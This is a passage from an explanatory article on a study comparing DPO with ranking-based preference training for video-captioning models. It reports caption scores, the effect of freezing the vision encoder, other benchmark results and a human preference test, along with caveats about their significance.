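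The researchers trained two small models, PerceptionLM (1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion), with three losses. DPO used only the top two captions in each chain. A one-winner loss compared the top caption with all the others but ignored the order of the rest. The ranking method used the whole chain under the Plackett-Luce model. All three included a small supervised term, without which the models lost the ability to write coherent text.

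Claude scored the resulting captions from 1 to 10. On one of the two video datasets, PerceptionLM's relevance score was 6.72 before training, 7.57 with either DPO or the one-winner loss, and 7.67 with ranking. Adding more wrong captions without their order apparently made no difference, while using the order helped a little. The comparison still gives ranking an advantage, because DPO did not receive all the pairs from each chain, which would have contained the same order.

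Ranking's advantage depended on training the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns video frames into vectors. Developers often freeze the encoder during DPO and train only the language model. The next table gives Qwen2.5-VL's scores on the same videos.

| Measure | DPO, encoder frozen | DPO, encoder trained | Ranking, encoder frozen | Ranking, encoder trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 7.33 | 7.35 | 7.34 | 7.46 |
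| Descriptiveness | 7.23 | 7.25 | 7.25 | 7.40 |
| Order of events | 7.61 | 7.60 | 7.64 | 7.75 |
| Fluency | 9.34 | 9.36 | 9.36 | 9.40 |

With a frozen encoder, ranking was no better than DPO, possibly because the encoder had discarded the small visual details that separate neighbouring captions, so the language model had nothing to learn from. The result also suggests that the trained model was using the video and not only the wording, but the experiment did not include a version without video to confirm this.

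The differences were smaller on other benchmarks. On questions with five long answers to choose from, PerceptionLM scored 64.4% with both DPO and ranking, while Qwen2.5-VL scored 82.6% with DPO and 83.2% with ranking. On VDC, another captioning benchmark, ranking helped PerceptionLM slightly but did not help Qwen2.5-VL.

People compared PerceptionLM's captions for 100 videos and preferred those it wrote after training with ranking to those it wrote after DPO, by 56% to 44%. If each video got one vote, the margin of error would be about ten points either way, so chance could explain the result. Ranking won by 61% to 39% when DPO used captions with errors inserted in the ordinary way, without building a chain. Much of the benefit may therefore come from how the researchers made the captions, and DPO can use those captions too.
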